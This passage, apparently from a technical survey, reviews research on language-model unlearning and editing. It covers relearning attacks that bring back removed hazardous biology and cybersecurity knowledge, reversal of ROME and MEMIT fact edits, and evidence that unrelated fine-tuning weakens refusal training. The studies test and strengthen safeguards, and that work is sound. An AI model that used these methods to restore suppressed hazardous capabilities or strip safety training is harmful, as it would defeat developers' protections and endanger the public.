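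Chen and colleagues compared the gap in 30 unlearned models that still worked reasonably well with how much each model relearned from a mixture of forgotten and retained authors. The rank correlation with relearning was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a larger value always went with less relearning. One of the five unlearning methods was their own, designed to produce a large gap, which could have exaggerated the result. Without the models it produced, the correlations were still −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

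The correlation is strong, but it does not quite test the mechanism. The argument about inactive channels applies when a model trains only on retained data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that those channels become active again when the training data include forgotten material, as they did in the 30-model comparison. The gap must also reflect something else, perhaps that a change concentrated on the weights most important for the forgotten material takes longer to reverse.

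The measure is also coarse. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU spread small changes over most of the network, so their gaps are all close to zero and are of little use for comparing their robustness. In the Qwen model, random noise had a larger gap than RMU (0.39% against 0.19%), although the noise had removed almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory more directly with their own method, forget-retain pruning, which makes the kind of change the theory favours. It sets a small share of the MLP weights to zero, choosing large weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Compared with RMU at similar levels of retained performance, it reduced the gain in extraction strength from retraining by a factor of 1.9 to 4.9. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter beyond the general damage that pruning does.

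### How long the knowledge stays away

Longer retraining on both groups of authors eventually reversed the unlearning from every method. The table shows extraction strength for 1B models that had unlearned 20 authors. The RMU and NPO models in it were trained separately from those in the earlier comparison.

| Epochs of retraining | Never learned them | RMU | NPO | Forget-retain pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
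| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

The training data included the answers being tested, so part of each rise is memorisation, which a test on held-out facts would exclude. The model that had never learned these authors shows how large that part might be. It needed ten epochs to reach 0.365, a level the RMU model passed within one epoch and the NPO model between three and five. The pruned model passed it after the fifth, so even the most selective edit left enough knowledge behind to make relearning considerably faster than learning from scratch.

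Pruning produced the extra delay but also lowered retained performance to 0.405, compared with 0.568 for NPO and 0.581 for RMU. After ten epochs of retraining, retained performance had recovered only to 0.504, still below the 0.575 of the model that had never learned the forgotten authors.

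## What later fine-tuning does to edited facts and alignment training

Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can also wear away changes that developers meant to keep, such as a corrected fact or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

### How an edit changes a weight matrix

ROME edits a fact by changing one matrix $W$ in one MLP. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, give the example of making a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Let $k$ be the vector that enters the matrix when the model reads her name. The matrix turns it into $Wk$, which helps later layers to produce "radium". ROME searches for an output $v$ that makes "krypton" the likely answer, then changes the matrix so that it turns $k$ into $v$. The smallest change that does this is

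$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}.$$

Multiplying by $k$ confirms that $W'k = v$. For any other input of the same length as $k$, the output shifts in proportion to the cosine of the angle between that input and $k$, so an input with a cosine of 0.6 gets 60% of the shift that $k$ gets, and one at right angles to $k$ gets none. ROME's full formula also takes into account which inputs are common in ordinary text, so that the edit changes their outputs less.

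The edit is added to the original matrix, so the original is still part of the sum. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits without seeing the original weights or knowing which fact had changed. They split the edited matrix into a sum of simple matrices ordered by size and dropped the largest ones, which tended to contain the edit. In GPT-2 XL, dropping the 11 largest restored the original next token for 94.5% of 310 edits. The best restoration rates were 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. Removing an edit did not always restore the original answer. With 15 matrices dropped, Llama 3 gave the new answer for 6% of the edits, the original for 80%, and neither for about 14%.

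Holmov and colleagues looked for weights that many edits have in common. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets some of the edited matrix's weights to zero. The mask zeroed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights. On 1,700 other edits, made with ROME or MEMIT in three models, it made the original answer more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask might work less well on other kinds of fact.

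One argument is that an edit writes an oversized signal into the residual stream, which later attention layers pick up at the expense of the old fact. Applying the mask during editing lowered ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. Most of these edits therefore seem to suppress the old fact rather than remove it, though the 38% that still succeeded must work in some other way.

### Edits after unrelated fine-tuning

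Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with intrinsic ones, which a model learned in pretraining. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, statements of other facts, film-review classification, or instructions with answers, after removing any text that shared key words with the tested facts.

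All the edits worked at first. Editing lowered the model's score on 100 intrinsic facts from 100% to around 80%, and the score stayed near 80% after every kind of fine-tuning. Edited facts generally faded more, but how much depended on the editor and the training data. ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst after fine-tuning on web text, reviews and instructions, whereas ROME edits survived best after fine-tuning on facts in a similar format. MALMEN edits survived about as well as intrinsic facts in three of the four tasks. However, MALMEN changed the last six layers and ROME changed an early one, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

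Intrinsic answers survived fine-tuning better than edited ones, even though the model had initially given them a probability of only about 60%, compared with above 99% for edited answers. Wen and Zhang suggest that this is because pretraining teaches a fact through many phrasings, while an edit often relies on a single phrasing and a few layers.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 edits that succeeded before and after training on common-sense reasoning questions. The editing method AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that existing knowledge barely uses. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, whereas full fine-tuning updates every weight.

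| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost intact but removed most of Llama 2's. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that edits to image-generating models also tend to degrade, and recommends LoRA for preserving them. The GPT-J results suggest the opposite, so a developer would have to test each combination.

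Freezing some layers during fine-tuning can help preserve edits. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edits near the start of the network lasted as well as intrinsic facts. But when Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers of Llama 2, the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72%. One possible reason for the difference is that training layers before the edit changes the vector $k$ that the edited matrix was designed to take as input, whereas training only later layers does not.

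Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them. In their comparison, the edit success rate after all-layer training is 98%, but in their main results for the same model, editor and number of edits, it is 48% to 66%. The conclusion is doubtful until someone explains this discrepancy.

Some failed edits began to work after fine-tuning, raising MEMIT's success rate in GPT-2 XL from 77.9% to 81.2%. One edit was meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made in one batch can interfere with each other, and that fine-tuning removed the interference. But "English" is also a common answer to such questions, so the model may have given it without the edit. Fine-tuning an unedited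 copy on the same data would show how often that happens.

### Losing the new fact without regaining the old one

An edit can fade without the old fact coming back. Wen and Zhang used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then trained the model on web text. These were its three most likely answers:

| Stage | Most likely answers and their probabilities |
|---|---|
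| Original model | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201, "the" 0.107 |
| After the edit | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004, Google 0.001 |
| After 0.4 epochs | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179, Nokia 0.004 |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147, Google 0.08 |

Across their 50 ROME edits, the model usually moved to a related term like this and seldom back to the original answer. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing when an edit changed Paris to Philadelphia and fine-tuning then changed the answer to London.

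Wen and Zhang infer that ROME erases the old knowledge well. The mask and matrix experiments suggest otherwise, since deleting parts of the edited matrix often brought the old answer back. Both results make sense if fine-tuning damages the edit without fully undoing it. About 80% of intrinsic facts survived the same training, so if fine-tuning had cancelled the edits, most of the old answers should have returned. Enough of each edit probably remained to suppress the old answer but not to produce the new one. The training text contained nothing about the edited facts, so no error signal favoured "Microsoft".

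A developer who fine-tunes a model to remove a malicious edit should therefore check both that the false answer is gone and that the correct one has returned.

### The elasticity argument

Alignment training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The theory predicts that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour (resistance) and that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when someone trains it in the opposite direction (rebound).

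The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If the model gives a token probability $p$, storing that token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed training text.

Ji and colleagues then treat the model as a compressor of limited size. They represent text as a tree of possible continuations and assume that the model captures only its upper levels. If it trains on several datasets $D_i$ together, it learns their probabilities averaged by size:

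$$p = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}.$$

If the pretraining corpus $D_1$ is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data $D_2$, the alignment data have a weight of about 0.01%.

Finally, they add a small dataset $D_3$ that stands for later fine-tuning. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data. Assuming that the probabilities in the tree follow a heavy-tailed distribution, they derive

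$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With $k = 10{,}000$, the fit to the alignment data should change roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining corpus. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one more.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets at once. Real fine-tuning comes last and its loss covers only the new data, so the pretraining corpus no longer contributes an error signal. The direction of the change is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the ratio of compressed to original length, so an increase is an improvement. Both quantities increase in their theorem, but they interpret this as the fit getting worse. The derivation therefore doesn't establish that later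 fine-tuning should damage alignment, and the evidence for elasticity comes from the experiments.

### Whether the way back is easier

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' (inverse alignment).

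The loss was lower for inverse alignment than for forward alignment in all 27 comparisons. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on instructions, the loss between the first and third checkpoints was 0.167 for inverse alignment and 0.235 for forward alignment. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 on truthful answers.

A lower loss need not indicate a restoring force, because the two directions use different training texts. If $q$ is the distribution of the answers and $p$ that of the model in training, the expected loss at the start is

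$$H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(q)$ is how unpredictable the answers are in themselves and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from them. Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives one of two answers 90% of the time and the later checkpoint gives it 60% of the time. The loss is 0.55 going back and 0.98 going forward, even though nothing in the example refers to pretraining.

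The later checkpoint had also trained on the earlier checkpoint's data, while the earlier one had not yet seen the later data. Returning to the earlier checkpoint may therefore be easier simply because it is nearby and the model already fits its data well. To distinguish this from a restoring force, an experimenter could compare two targets that are equally far from the starting checkpoint and have equally predictable answers, but only one of which is closer to the pretrained model.

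The rebound experiment is harder to dismiss. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 opposite examples. Models trained on more of the initial examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

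Part of this follows from ordinary gradient descent. A model that almost always writes positive reviews makes larger errors on negative ones, so its first updates are larger. Larger models may also learn faster from few examples in any direction. But larger errors alone would explain only why the more positive models catch up with the others, not why they fall below them. Extra training on reviews may have sharpened the features that distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and later training could then reverse them.

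Rebound also appeared when Ji and colleagues trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. This could be a return to pretrained behaviour from either direction, but ordinary learning explains it equally well. Unrelated training data would give a clearer test, since only a restoring force should then bring the old behaviour back. Fine-tuning a model after editing its facts comes close to such a test, and the original answers rarely returned. This evidence is imperfect because an edit changes one matrix rather than training the model on a dataset.

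### Choosing training samples by gradient size

Even without a restoring force, some training samples may damage alignment more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suspected that the samples with the largest gradients do the most damage, because the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training text on those samples. They measured the gradient size, $G_i = \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta)\|$, of each sample in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, and fine-tuned models on different fifths of the set.

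Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of 520 harmful requests. Training on the samples with the largest gradients raised the rate to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for samples near the median. The large-gradient samples also left the model's output closer to that of its pretrained version.

Their method first discards samples in each batch whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean. From the rest, it selects those with gradients closest to the median, up to a fifth of the batch. Bach and colleagues applied it while training each of three models in four stages, first on Dolly, then on school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the four stages, and the average score on the last three tasks.

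| Model | Unsafe, all samples | Unsafe, random selection | Unsafe, median gradients | Task score, all samples | Task score, median gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Random selection controls for the smaller amount of data, so most of the improvement in the two Qwen models came from which samples the method chose. In Llama, about half of the improvement came from using less data. Choosing the samples with the smallest gradients made all three models even safer, with unsafe rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered their task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Keeping every sample but capping the size of each gradient lowered Qwen2.5's unsafe rate only to 31.2%. The selection method increases training time by about half.

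Bach and colleagues present elasticity as the likely mechanism, but their own audit of Dolly suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the examples with large gradients have short answers. Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group, 54.6 near the median and 201.7 in the small-gradient group. Many in the large-gradient group came from classification and other short-answer tasks, where the text is far terser than the model's usual style. Length can also affect gradient size directly, because token gradients can partly cancel when the loss is averaged over many tokens. If those gradients were independent, the difference in length would make the shortest group's gradients about four times as large as the longest group's, whereas the measured ratio was twelve.

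Training on very short answers might weaken refusals by changing how the model begins its replies, even if the pretraining corpus has no influence. It could also make the output more like the pretrained model's, since the longer style probably came from alignment training. Gradient direction does little to distinguish this effect of format from an influence of the pretraining corpus. In parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights than median-sized ones did (a cosine of 0.119 against 0.104 in one Qwen matrix), but the middle layers showed no difference. Repeating the selection among answers of equal length would show whether gradient size matters apart from format.

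## How to tell whether a capability was removed or only hidden

A low score after unlearning may mean that the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. Control engineers have a similar problem, because a controller that keeps a machine on course also hides signs of a failing part.

### Faults that feedback hides

In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) simulated a hovercraft that steers with two fans. They sent a healthy craft through five waypoints and recorded the commands to its motors. When they replayed those commands with 20% less thrust from the left fan, the craft missed its waypoints, and the fault was obvious after the second one. With feedback control on, a craft with the same fault followed the route.

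Since the route no longer showed the fault, they measured the motor's electrical resistance, which rises as this kind of fault develops and which they could calculate from voltage and current. They also measured how strongly the craft turned for the effort the controller put into the fans, and calibrated this measure on a real hovercraft at thrust losses of 0%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The turning measure works only while the faulty motor is running, so a test has to use the part it is meant to check.

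Slowly developing faults are harder to catch because they start small. Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *ToMFIR-based Detection and Estimation for Incipient Actuator Faults*, combine the part of a fault that shows in the output with the part that the controller has compensated for. Let $y$ and $u$ be the real machine's output and command, $y_0$ and $u_0$ those of a healthy machine, and $G_0$ the healthy machine's response to a command. Their measure is

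$$(y - y_0) - G_0(u - u_0) = y - G_0 u,$$

the gap between what the machine does and what a healthy one would do with the same command. In the two-actuator example, the state stayed at 0.5 under a command that would balance a healthy plant at 1.8, so the output error is 0 but this measure is −1.3. Wu and colleagues simulated a hypersonic vehicle whose elevator actuator lost 1% of its effectiveness. The vehicle's motion barely changed, and a detector that used only the outputs struggled to find the fault, but the combined measure revealed it.

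A model's test score alone does not show whether a capability was removed or only hidden. To find out, a researcher can inspect the model's internal signals, for example with linear probes, or disturb the model, for example by retraining it, and measure its response. Linear probes read activations, so they can miss information that is present only in the weights, as they did with the unlearning method RMU. Retraining has become the main test of whether unlearning worked.

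### Training on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning test trains a model on the forgotten material and checks whether it knows that material again. But a model that had lost the knowledge could pass by learning it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by randomly dividing the facts to be unlearned into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They unlearn both sets, retrain the model on $T$ alone, and test it on $V$.

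The facts have to be independent, so that knowing those in $T$ doesn't help anyone guess those in $V$. For example, learning when other events happened doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If retraining on those other dates makes a model reliably give the right years for events in $V$, the information must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger define removal in the same spirit. If $Y$ is the correct answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal requires

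$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the organisation been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights should show no predictable difference.

They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

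If the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one 60%, the rate is 92%. On four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would still get about 25%, so its rate in this example would be 38% rather than zero.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, retraining it on 628 facts and testing it on 157. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since unlearning should apply to a fact in any format. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, which included dates of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, every recovery rate was above 88%. Even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on retained material down to 25%, retraining still brought back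 most of the dates.

The result differed for random birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. The rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to what guessing would give if the original model scored nearly 100%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

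They also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The layers that had learned the birthdays therefore stayed unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays was 82%. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

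### Smaller recoveries in later work

Some newer methods do much better on the same kind of test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it on Llama 3.1 8B. One of the methods the paper builds on, MLP Breaking, trains each MLP so that its output on the text to be forgotten is at right angles to its original output. The paper combines MLP Breaking with CIR, which removes the strongest shared directions from each weight update, and with its own method, MCU, which removes the strongest directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on $V$ before and after retraining on $T$.

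| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The models in the last row still scored about 64% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original, so general damage doesn't explain their resistance. The results also support the idea that ordinary unlearning leaves weak traces that retraining can amplify. When Xiao and colleagues removed 32 randomly chosen directions, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose to 37.6% after retraining, compared with 31.6% when they removed the strongest 32.

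Papers use "recovery" to mean different things, so comparing them takes some care. Xiao and colleagues and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) report the gain in accuracy during retraining instead of Deeb and Roger's ratio. The gain depends on where the model starts. On cybersecurity, adding MCU cut the gain from 17.0 points to 5.7, but about half of that improvement came from a higher score before retraining. Without MCU, the model scored 20.2% before retraining, which is worse than guessing. That may be chance, or the model may have learned to avoid right answers, which it could do only if it still had information about them. Accuracy after retraining, compared with guessing, is a better measure of what an attacker gets.

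### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Deeb and Roger's argument depends on the assumption that learning the facts in $T$ doesn't help a model infer those in $V$. They checked this by training a model that had never seen the birthdays on those in $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ reached 31.2%, somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing, but this was the best result from several training settings on a small test.

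Other datasets fail the same check. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose significantly. They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the benchmark. An unlearned model could improve in the same way even if it had kept none of the removed knowledge.

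Even a prompt can supply information that the model lacks. A common test searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so that Feng and colleagues estimate are needed to specify the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions. To show that this could matter, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a prompt on that model using seven questions. The same prompt raised the accuracy of the original model, which had never had that training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have carried answers across or only helped the model handle the question format, but in neither case did it reverse any unlearning.

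Some recoveries are convincing despite these problems. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining an RMU model on five samples from the retain set raised its score on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples of permitted text are probably too few to teach a whole field, which suggests the knowledge was still in the model.

When the training data include the forgotten material, any capable model will eventually learn it, so the fair question is how much faster the unlearned model does so than one that never knew it. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, covers a measure of this kind. Relearn time is the number of epochs a model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original accuracy. The Anamnesis Index compares the two models:

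$$\text{AIN} = \frac{\text{relearn time of the unlearned model}}{\text{relearn time of a model trained without the data}}.$$

A value near 1 means past exposure gives no advantage, and a value near 0 means much of the knowledge survived. The TOFU experiment with ten epochs of retraining allows a similar calculation, with the never-trained model's final score as the target. The ratio is below 0.1 for RMU, between 0.3 and 0.5 for NPO, and between 0.5 and 1 for forget-retain pruning.

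Without the baseline, the same data can be misleading. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports on image classifiers trained without one class of image, repeated for ten classes. Their accuracy on the missing class was 0%, but an existing relearning attack raised it to between 39% and 86%. Anyone who assumed these were unlearned models would conclude that knowledge of the class was only hidden, although the models had never been trained on it.

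*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models that represent facts as links between entities. It gives the unlearned model and a reference model the same further training, on data that contain none of the forgotten facts, and counts only how much more the unlearned model recovers than the reference model.

Large language models usually have no reference model to compare against. Training another copy without any text on hazardous biology would cost as much as training the original, and unlearning was supposed to avoid that expense. Researchers can train a reference for small models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), for example, plots relearning curves alongside those of a model trained on filtered data. Deeb and Roger's design is useful for large models because it replaces the reference model with independent facts, on which a model without the knowledge should stay near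 the level of guessing.

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the reference. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators after 50 training updates. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a generator retrained without it, but on photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced more. Since a model can't lose more than all of its knowledge of a class, slower relearning than the reference must mean that unlearning damaged the model or made it harder to train to produce that class.

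### When a broken model looks robust

A model that can no longer do anything will also fail to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou designed TRIAGE, published in September 2026, to detect such cases by comparing three kinds of text: the material to forget, neighbouring material that the model should keep (such as ordinary virology), and general text from Wikipedia. For each kind of text $C$, they measure how sensitive the loss is to every weight,

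$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

and calculate how much unlearning changed the whole list of sensitivities, as a percentage of its original size.

TRIAGE classes an update as a no-op if sensitivities change by less than 1.5% on all three kinds of text (forgotten, neighbouring and general). It classes an update as globally destructive if the change on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two changes. It divides the remaining updates by whether they affected the forgotten material more than its neighbours. Gradient ascent meets the test for globally destructive, since it changed sensitivities by 15.26% on general text and 6.86% on neighbouring text, a ratio of 2.2. RMU does not meet it, since it changed them by only 0.24% on general text and 7.05% on hazardous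 text, a ratio of 0.03.

Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 with the same budget and measured the accuracy each regained on the hazardous questions. The table reports perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, relative to the original model.

| Group | Change on hazardous text | Change on general text | Perplexity on general text | Accuracy regained |
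|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op (ATU, RSV, Obliviate) | below 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | 1.0–1.7 times | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Active but working (RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO) | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 1.0–1.1 times | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Globally destructive (gradient ascent, GD, LoKU+FILA) | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 100–1,000 times | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Ranking methods by how little accuracy their models regained would put gradient ascent level with methods that had barely changed the model, and both ahead of RMU. The barely changed models had nothing to regain because they still answered correctly, while the gradient ascent models were so damaged that they could no longer answer anything.

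Perplexity and accuracy on general questions also showed the destruction, so a developer may not need TRIAGE to notice it. TRIAGE adds information about neighbouring material, but this is harder to interpret. DPO changed the sensitivities there by 17.8%, yet accuracy on neighbouring questions fell by only 6.6%. The change in sensitivities could be hidden damage or have no practical effect. Across the 11 models, larger changes on hazardous text tended to go with more relearning, so a large change there does not indicate lasting removal.

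Leaving broken models in a comparison can reverse its conclusion. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 36 unlearned versions of a model that answers questions about images. Across all 36, lower accuracy on the forgotten material correlated with greater distance from a model retrained without that material. Excluding the collapsed models reversed the correlation.

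A collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Xu and colleagues carried out 100 successive unlearning requests on a six-billion-parameter model by training it on random labels. Accuracy on both forgotten and retained material fell below 1%, but relearning restored it to 80.8% and 65.3%, respectively, which is close to the original levels. When they used a learning rate six times as high, accuracy fell about as low, but relearning restored it only to 4.3% and 2.8%.

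### Ablation with later components frozen and free

Self-repair causes the same masking within a single run. Later components compensate for the ablated one, so the total effect of the ablation understates that component's contribution. Researchers who want to know which components support a capability should therefore measure each ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with their outputs frozen at their values from the intact run.

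*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a simple way to take the frozen measurement. The model runs normally to the end, where the researcher subtracts the head's output from the residual stream and adds the replacement. No later component receives the altered stream, so the change in the logits is the direct effect.

If removing a component lowers the logit more when later components are frozen than when they are free to change, that is a sign of self-repair. The opposite result suggests what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.8, the other 0.3 comes from later components working less well.

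The direct effect can also mislead. An early head may be essential because later heads use its output, even if it contributes almost nothing directly to the answer. Freezing everything after it would make it look unimportant. Freezing only the components suspected of compensating leaves the other routes open. Ahmad and colleagues add that methods that read a component's contribution directly from its output become less reliable the further the component is from the final layer. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

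Testing components one at a time can also understate their importance. In the models where two neurons carried most of the true-or-false signal, Ahmad and colleagues weakened each neuron separately and then both together. When the weakening was slight, the response of later components to the joint change was larger than the sum of their responses to the separate changes, because in each separate test the other neuron had kept supplying part of the signal.

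Ablation can also reveal hidden knowledge directly. If an unlearned model scores higher on questions about the unlearned material when a component is switched off, but not when random components are, that component was probably suppressing knowledge the model still had. The test uses no training data, so the model cannot have learned the answers from it.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that someone could afford to run on a model, and $\mathcal{A}'$ the ones that a tester actually tries. Then

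$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}'} \text{accuracy after } a \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{accuracy after } a.$$

The test result is a lower bound on how much of the capability an attacker could recover. Recovering the capability with an attack that fails on a suitable baseline shows that the knowledge was still there. If an attack doesn't recover it, another still might.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, since retraining on $T$ would then not recover $V$. Layered unlearning is a step toward such a method because it is meant to build several inhibitors instead of one. A low recovery rate would therefore be weaker evidence of removal for layered unlearning than for RMU.

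Testers can raise the lower bound by trying more kinds of training. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer samples when the retraining data matched the format of the unlearning data, so a tester who knows only one format may underestimate an attacker who tries several. Longer training can also change the result. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best score from six epochs.

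However, picking the best of many runs favors lucky ones. Deeb and Roger estimate a sampling error of up to 5.5 percentage points for their tests, which is as large as some of the recoveries reported for newer methods. *When Forgotten Facts Return* limits this bias by choosing the strongest attack settings on half of the test facts.

Broad skills are even harder to test. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code is hard to divide into independent pieces so that testers can train on some and test on the rest. Testers instead have to compare how quickly the model relearns the skill with how quickly a model that never had it learns it, and they can seldom make that comparison for the largest models.

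## Blocking a concept while the model is being trained

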